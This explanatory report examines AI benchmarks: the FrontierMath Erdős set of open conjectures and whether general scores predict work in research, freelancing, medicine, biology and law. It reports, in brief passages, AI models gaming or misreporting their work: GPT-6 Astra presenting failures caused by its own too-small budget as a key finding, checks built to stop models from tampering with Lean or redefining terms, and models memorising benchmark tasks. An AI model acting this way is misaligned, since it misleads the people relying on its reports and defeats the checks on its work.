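Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In August 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them open. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and many of the first that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Bloom had criticised using the whole list as a benchmark.

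For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that seemed the most difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He set no limit on difficulty and did not aim for a particular number of problems. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective", and the list leans towards his own interests as well as Erdős's.

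Solving one problem should not immediately solve another, but the 68 problems are not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and one new idea might help with several of them. Three others are conflicting answers to the same question about colouring the plane, so a proof of one would disprove the other two.

Fifty of the Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed the translations. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can use Lean, other mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but has no internet access.

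A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, checks the proofs in a separate environment. It accepts only proofs of the exact original statement that use permitted axioms. This setup prevents a model from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or from tampering with its own copy of Lean.

At the launch on 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), disproving problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

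GPT-6 Astra's run did not quite follow the protocol. OpenAI had not published the model's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. This correction may slightly understate the model's ability, because the model had planned its work around a budget that appeared larger than $300.

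GPT-6 Astra's lead of two problems is weak evidence that it is better than the other models, since the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.5. All five scores are also close to zero. The Wilson interval for the true success rate extends up to about 5% for a model that solved none of the 68 problems, and runs from 1% to 10% for GPT-6 Astra.

Repeated attempts give better evidence. Epoch AI reran GPT-6 Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and other changes to the setup. The table includes the launch run.

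| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring graphs that are almost bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: when a graph must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
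| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. If another model had an 80% chance of solving each, it would have failed both in its single run only 4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was therefore probably much more capable than the other four models on these two problems.

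### From 3% to a quarter of the problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, eight weeks after the launch. The 17 include the five in the table. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of 6 October, which *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes as 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI withdrew some of the preprints two days later, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

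The rise from 3% to 25% does not measure any one model's progress, because the 3% is a pass@1 score with a fixed budget and the 25% counts every problem that anyone solved by any method. If ten models each had an independent 3% chance of solving each problem, together they would be expected to solve about 26%.

Real attempts are much less independent, as GPT-6 Astra's additional runs show. The model made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems it never solved. It may still be able to solve some of these, since a model that solves a problem a third of the time would fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time. Running the model again raised the number of solved problems from two to five, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

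Stronger models and different methods therefore probably explain the other 12 solutions better than repetition does. OpenAI used an unreleased internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, which leaves little room for human guidance. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This is a modest amount, but the average covers all 372 results, and the problems on Bloom's list may have taken much more.

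OpenAI also had an advantage unrelated to mathematical ability. It could publish a proof in ordinary mathematical language and add a Lean version later, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to both find and formalise the proof for $300. Nobody has run the internal model under Epoch AI's conditions, so it is not known how much each factor contributed.

The number of published solutions doesn't show the success rate, because 372 solutions could come from 500 attempted problems or 10,000. OpenAI has improved on earlier announcements by publishing statistics on how many problems it attempted. Bloom's list provides an independent check, since he chose the problems before the release. But the list had been public for five weeks by then, so a company could have concentrated on those problems.

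The choice of problems affects scores at least as much as the budget does. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a random sample of 100 conjectures from OEIS Open with a budget of $200 per problem, but none of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős with $300 per problem. Both benchmarks use Lean and similar tools, but most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention. For almost half of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence cites no literature.

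On OEIS Open, whose problems are easier, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share solved by roughly ten percentage points. Whether the same holds for Bloom's problems is unclear, because Epoch AI's additional attempts did not vary the budget systematically.

### When solved problems leave the test

Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI's rule is to remove any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. In October 2026, the latest published cutoff among the models it had tested was June, so it had not yet had to remove any problems. If it tested a model trained on text up to November 2026, it would have to remove at least 17 of the 68.

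This makes comparisons with older models unfair. Both problems that GPT-6 Astra solved at launch are among the 17, so its score on the remaining 51 is zero. The same happens to any model whose published solutions predate the new cutoff. A new model can't score lower than these older models, even if it is weaker.

Comparing each model's score on the problems that were still unsolved at the time has a different flaw. The problems removed after being solved are mostly the easier ones, so 5% of the remaining 51 would probably be a better result than 5% of the original 68. However, the published solutions may contain methods that help with related problems, such as the other questions about Sidon sets. The error bars also grow as the set shrinks.

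The fairest comparisons are between models with similar training cutoffs. If a new model can't solve a removed problem that an older model solved, even though it may have seen the solution, that is also evidence against the new model.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes frozen, numbered subsets of its collection, which keep the questions the same while the collection grows, but solutions can still enter the training data. Epoch AI retires a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems as soon as anyone solves it and gives no percentage scores. It accepts that this approach cannot rank models. The benchmark can show when AI first solves a problem of a given importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

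### The Fields medallists' objection

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September 2026, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as benchmarks.

The medallists mainly argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because people usually had to develop new ideas to solve them. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas, connecting them to earlier work and teaching them to students. Companies can now produce solutions much faster than mathematicians can absorb them. They also say that companies often rush to announce results without a proper write-up or adequate credit to earlier work.

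In his essay, Tao explains this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. He divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and incorporating it into the standard theory. Benchmarks like FrontierMath Erdős measure only the first two stages.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) criticises it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that machine-checked proofs extend this practice. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals rewarded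 producing papers long before AI.

The main argument for using open problems as a test is that they directly measure whether AI can find new mathematics, which the other benchmarks only approximate. Bloom's list also addresses some of the medallists' complaints about how companies behave, because Epoch AI publishes the failures and costs along with the successes. The list does not remove the incentive to race, and publicly listing the most interesting open problems could even strengthen that incentive.

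Solving an open problem can still be good evidence of problem-solving ability, but the objection limits what the score shows about a contribution to mathematics. For example, the benchmark would count the proofs for problems 548 and 571 as one solved problem each. GPT-6 Astra's proof for problem 548 is short and elegant, and Bloom could summarise the idea in a paragraph. He considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and expects that mathematicians will need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

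## Do general scores predict work in specialised fields?

A computer can check a Lean proof, but no program can decide whether a diagnosis helped a patient or a contract protects a client. Many people who consult leaderboards want a model for this kind of work, but the scores mostly come from other tasks.

### How to test prediction in a field

The evaluator first needs an outcome that practitioners accept as success, such as a report an editor would publish or a protein that binds its target in the laboratory. Experts then grade the results without knowing which model or person produced them. Including some human work shows how strict the graders are.

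OpenAI used a design like this for GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared an AI's work with a human's without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1 at least as good as the human in 47.6% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 38.8%, although GPT-5 was the stronger model on most general benchmarks. OpenAI noted that Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The ranking can therefore depend on which outcome is measured, and a client who cared only about accuracy might have preferred GPT-5.

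The evaluator also needs enough models. With four, chance alone would make the ranking in the field match or exactly reverse the ranking on a general benchmark 8% of the time, so even a perfect match isn't significant at the 5% level. With five models, a perfect match is significant. With six, the rank correlation has to be at least 0.89 to be significant.

A general score can rank models correctly for a field without predicting how much better one will be than another. To check the size of the differences, an evaluator can compare general scores with the odds of success in the field. Suppose models with general scores of 150, 155 and 160 complete 20%, 33% and 50% of a field's tasks. Their odds of success are 1 to 4, 1 to 2 and 1 to 1, so every five points doubles the odds, and a model scoring 165 should complete about 67%. If it completes only 45%, the general score no longer predicts performance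 in the field at the top of the range.

Noisy grading makes prediction look worse than it is. The correlation an evaluator observes is approximately

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the general score × reliability of the field score)

If the true correlation is 0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the general score and 0.6 for the grades on specialised work, the observed correlation would be about 0.59. Having two experts grade each piece of work makes the grades more reliable. It is also worth checking whether the general score predicts better than a model's release date, since newer models tend to do better at almost everything.

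None of the studies described below in medicine, biology or law does all of this. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety come closest, by testing several models on ordinary professional work.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* proposed that people repeatedly test AI on tasks they regularly do at work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried this in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI then expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, which grade models by the standard it applies to its own employees.

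The October 2026 test had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch AI gave each of six models its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context as a new hire would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses rubrics that list what an employee's work would have to achieve, and a model's score is the share of those items it meets. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A score of 100% would mean the task could safely be left to the model. At 65%, a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

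A rubric average can rise a lot before much of the work becomes acceptable. Suppose a task has 20 items, acceptable work must meet all of them, and a model meets each one independently. If its chance of meeting each item is 82%, it would produce acceptable work about 2% of the time. At 95%, it would still do so only about 36% of the time. Real items aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues add that the models may have been meeting the easier items.

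The models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 put too much information into a chart it was asked to design in Epoch AI's style, although it had plenty of examples to follow.

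In November, Hong reported a new round of tests on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models met the lower standard that Epoch AI expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to use them to grade such work.

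The 17-point gap is large, but it is based on few tasks. If November's test also had 11 tasks, the gap would be barely statistically significant if the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, and not significant if the standard deviation were 30. The test also covers only one organisation's work, much of it writing and charts about AI.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose them. It had already dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If tasks are removed once models can do them, models will keep failing the test, so the list of removed tasks is as informative as the scores.

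Early evidence from a separate Epoch AI study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), similarly suggests that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests models on 240 freelance projects in fields including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The projects were worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

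The best rate on the index rose from 2.5% at its release to about 16% by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could grade before the US government restricted access to the model. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of all 240 projects.

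The table lists the results alongside scores on FrontierCode, a benchmark that requires production-quality code. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports the FrontierCode scores, which come from Anthropic.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Projects out of 240 | FrontierCode, hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 13.4% |
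| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 5.7% |

The tests rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between them vary in size. Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.6 times GPT-5.5's on FrontierCode but only 1.4 times on the freelance projects. More general scores also put Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5, with 88% against a reported 72.5% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed the size of Claude Fable 5's lead less clearly, since its top seven models that summer were within four points of one another.

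Claude Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is statistically significant regardless of how many projects both models completed. Opus 4.8's lead of five over GPT-5.5 is too small to be significant on the exact paired test. The Center for AI Safety also gave Claude Fable 5 a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50 for the others, because the model's higher price per token would otherwise have left many projects unfinished.

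The setup has improved since the index appeared, so better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. Each model now works for up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the model then revises it.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, two to three times the human figures. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help track relative progress, but its percentages greatly overstated how far automation had advanced. One of GPT-5.5's failures shows why the judge's scores were too high. The brief asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive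 picture with an image generator but delivered a crude, malformed 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the defects.

### Medicine: from licensing exams to patients

Medicine has the clearest evidence on what happens between a good score and a good outcome, because researchers have run randomised trials.

The usual medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam, whose pass mark is roughly 60%. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% in December 2022, and within a year researchers at Microsoft had raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% with elaborate prompting. Scores this high leave little room to compare models. The questions also leave out much of a doctor's job, since each one describes a patient with the relevant symptoms and test results already selected.

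In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI replaced exam questions with 5,000 realistic conversations, some with patients and some with health workers. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. For example, suppose the criteria give 10 points for sending the patient to hospital and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deduct 8 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A reply that sends the patient to hospital but also suggests an unsafe dose, without asking about the pain, scores 2 out of 15.

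GPT-4o scored 32% on HealthBench and o3 scored 60%, so the benchmark separated models that had done well on exams. Physicians wrote the grading criteria, but a language model, GPT-4.1, applied them. OpenAI checked its grading on a subset of criteria and found that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. A physician's list of criteria is a much better proxy for good advice than an exam answer, but HealthBench grades only the model's reply and can't show what the patient does next.

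Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common medical problems. The researchers gave these to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

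The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model working alone | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better. GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 in choosing an action would be a large gap on a leaderboard, but it gave GPT-4o's users no clear advantage.

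In the transcripts, information seems to have been lost in both directions. People often told the model only some of the symptoms in their scenario. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in around two thirds of conversations, but usually among several suggestions, and many people didn't pick it out. Bean, Payne and colleagues also compared the results with the models' scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions, and found that the scores predicted little about how users would do. When a language model played the patients instead, the results were better than those with real people and did not track them well.

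The participants were imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask more often about symptoms the user has left out, which HealthBench rewards. Finding out whether this has closed the gap would require a similar trial of current models.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult cases. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

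A better-designed tool can do more with the same kind of model. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a system based on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' notes in the background and alerts them to possible problems. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues reported that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. GPT-4o's exam scores would not have distinguished this deployment from the one in the British trial. In Nairobi, the clinicians knew what to record, and the tool didn't depend on anyone asking it the right question.

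None of these studies compared enough models to show whether a higher-scoring one would help patients more. But they show that how people use a model can matter more than which model they use.

### Biology: from questions to the laboratory

Much of the knowledge that laboratory work requires is not in textbooks. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues tried to measure it with over 300 questions that practising virologists wrote about experiments that had gone wrong. Many include an image, such as a photograph of a failed result. A model gets credit only for selecting exactly the correct statements from a list, which makes guessing difficult.

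Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions they attempted. Taken literally, these scores would mean that a beginner with o3 could get better advice than most specialists could give.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site tested how much such advice helps. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They spent up to eight weeks on practical virology tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

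These rates correspond to four and five people, a floor effect so severe that the main comparison could have detected only a very large benefit. The individual tasks are more informative. The group with AI did better on four of the five, and 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, but the data were also compatible with no benefit or a more than twofold one. A moderate benefit is therefore plausible, though the benchmark would have led most readers to expect a large one. A written test doesn't measure skill at pipetting, keeping cells sterile or noticing that something looks odd, and a beginner may not know which problem to ask about.

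Models can also contribute designs for others to test. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* that OpenAI made 322 proteins designed by GPT-6.2 and found that 35 (11%) bound to their targets. Biologists accept binding as an outcome, and it doesn't depend on a grader's taste. But one model's hit rate can't show whether benchmark scores predict hit rates, and some targets are much easier to bind than others.

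In a direct test, several models would design proteins for the same targets, and a laboratory would test the designs without knowing which model made each one. Distinguishing hit rates of 11% and 6% with 80% power would take about 480 designs per model, and more if designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together. The size of such an experiment may be why comparisons between models usually rely on written questions.

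### Law

A legal question often has several defensible answers, so recent benchmarks mark long answers against criteria written by lawyers. Scale AI's *PRBench* (2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with more than 19,000 criteria written by 182 professionals. An AI judge applies the criteria, as in HealthBench. The best model scored 37% on the hard legal questions. Models often made wrong judgements, reasoned incompletely or didn't show how they reached their answers. These faults matter because a lawyer has to check the reasoning before signing anything.

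*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 127 law students completed six legal assignments with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a product that retrieves legal sources) or without AI. Both tools made the students considerably faster. o1-preview improved the quality of their analysis more than Vincent AI did, but it also led to more invented content. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as little invented content as work done without AI. A law firm could reasonably prefer either tool, so a single score for legal work would not be enough to choose between them.

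### Why good scores fail to carry over

The studies above differ widely, but the models fail for similar reasons. Often the model lacks context. A typical benchmark question contains everything needed to answer it, but in practice the client may have left out the important fact or put it in a file that nobody mentioned. Surge AI, which sells training data and evaluations, built a tax benchmark around this problem. Its 50 cases contain 1,789 files, with incomplete instructions and conflicting records.

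In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a woman who had moved out of her flat asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would qualify for a tax exclusion of up to $250,000. It didn't warn her that delaying the sale past about the end of August 2027 would lose her the exclusion, which could be expensive. A benchmark that marked only the answer to her question would have given the agent full credit.

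That failure arose partly because the goal was open-ended. The client wanted to avoid unnecessary tax, and answering the question was only part of that. Epoch AI found the same contrast in its own tests. Models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to decide what made an experiment informative or a chart readable. Questions with one checkable answer can't test this judgement, because the question writer has already made those decisions. In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed benchmarks of economically valuable work and concluded that progress on them will correlate with usefulness, but that even their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

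A general score built from existing benchmarks gives most weight to the skills those benchmarks cover, and some skills are missing from them. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions. Coverage was best in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 15 of 60 in science. The unevenness is hard to dispute, although Mercor sells data for AI evaluation and so has an interest in finding gaps.

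The Remote Labor Index suggests that how long a task takes a person is a poor substitute for testing the skills it needs. Models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a game in real time, tasks that a skilled person does quickly.

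Developers train models to do well on benchmarks, which raises scores more than ability. Even without the actual questions, a model can learn a benchmark's format and the tricks its questions often require by practising on thousands of similar ones, much as students do when coached for a school exam. Hong and colleagues list this among the reasons that benchmark scores have outpaced economic impact. OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified involved a more direct form of the problem, in which models had memorised tasks.

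An evaluator can sometimes tell whether a model failed because it lacked context, a clear goal or a skill by changing one thing at a time. If the model does much better when given the missing file, it lacked context. If it does better when told what a good result looks like, the goal was unclear. If neither helps, the model probably lacks a skill, and new tasks of the same kind in an unfamiliar format will show whether earlier training had hidden that gap.

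### Where general scores do predict the order

General scores predict specialised work much better when the models are far apart in ability. On HealthBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3 60%, and almost any general benchmark would have ranked them in the same order. In Epoch AI's October test, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled well. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all beat every earlier model. Someone choosing between this year's leading model and one from two years ago has little need for a test in their own field.

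Even here there are exceptions, such as Gemini 3 Pro. It came first on the cleaned Omni-MATH problems when graded by the better of the two AI judges, but completed only 3 of the 240 freelance projects (1.25%), behind much older systems. A few more successes would have changed its place, but the result shows that a high mathematics score guarantees little about performance in video editing or floor plans.

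The leading models' general scores are close together, which weakens any correlation with specialised work, and the results are mixed. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the two tied on Epoch AI's own work. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, with GPT-6.2 Astra close behind, but their scores on Epoch AI's work were far apart.

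Another new test, GDPx, ranks those two models in the opposite order. It comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, law, materials science and software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain in *GDPx* that they chose fields where they expect frontier models to earn the most, and left out others such as government and property. When the test launched in early November, the best model scored only 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was in first place by the end of the month, although it did badly at software engineering.

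GDPx has about 19 tasks per field if they are evenly divided, too few to rank close models within a field. But its overall result and Epoch AI's can both be right, because building data tools is one of the five areas in Epoch AI's test, and software was already a relative weakness of GPT-6 Astra in September. A near tie on a general index can mean that two models are equally good at most things, or that each is clearly better at different work. A buyer can tell which only by testing both on their own tasks.
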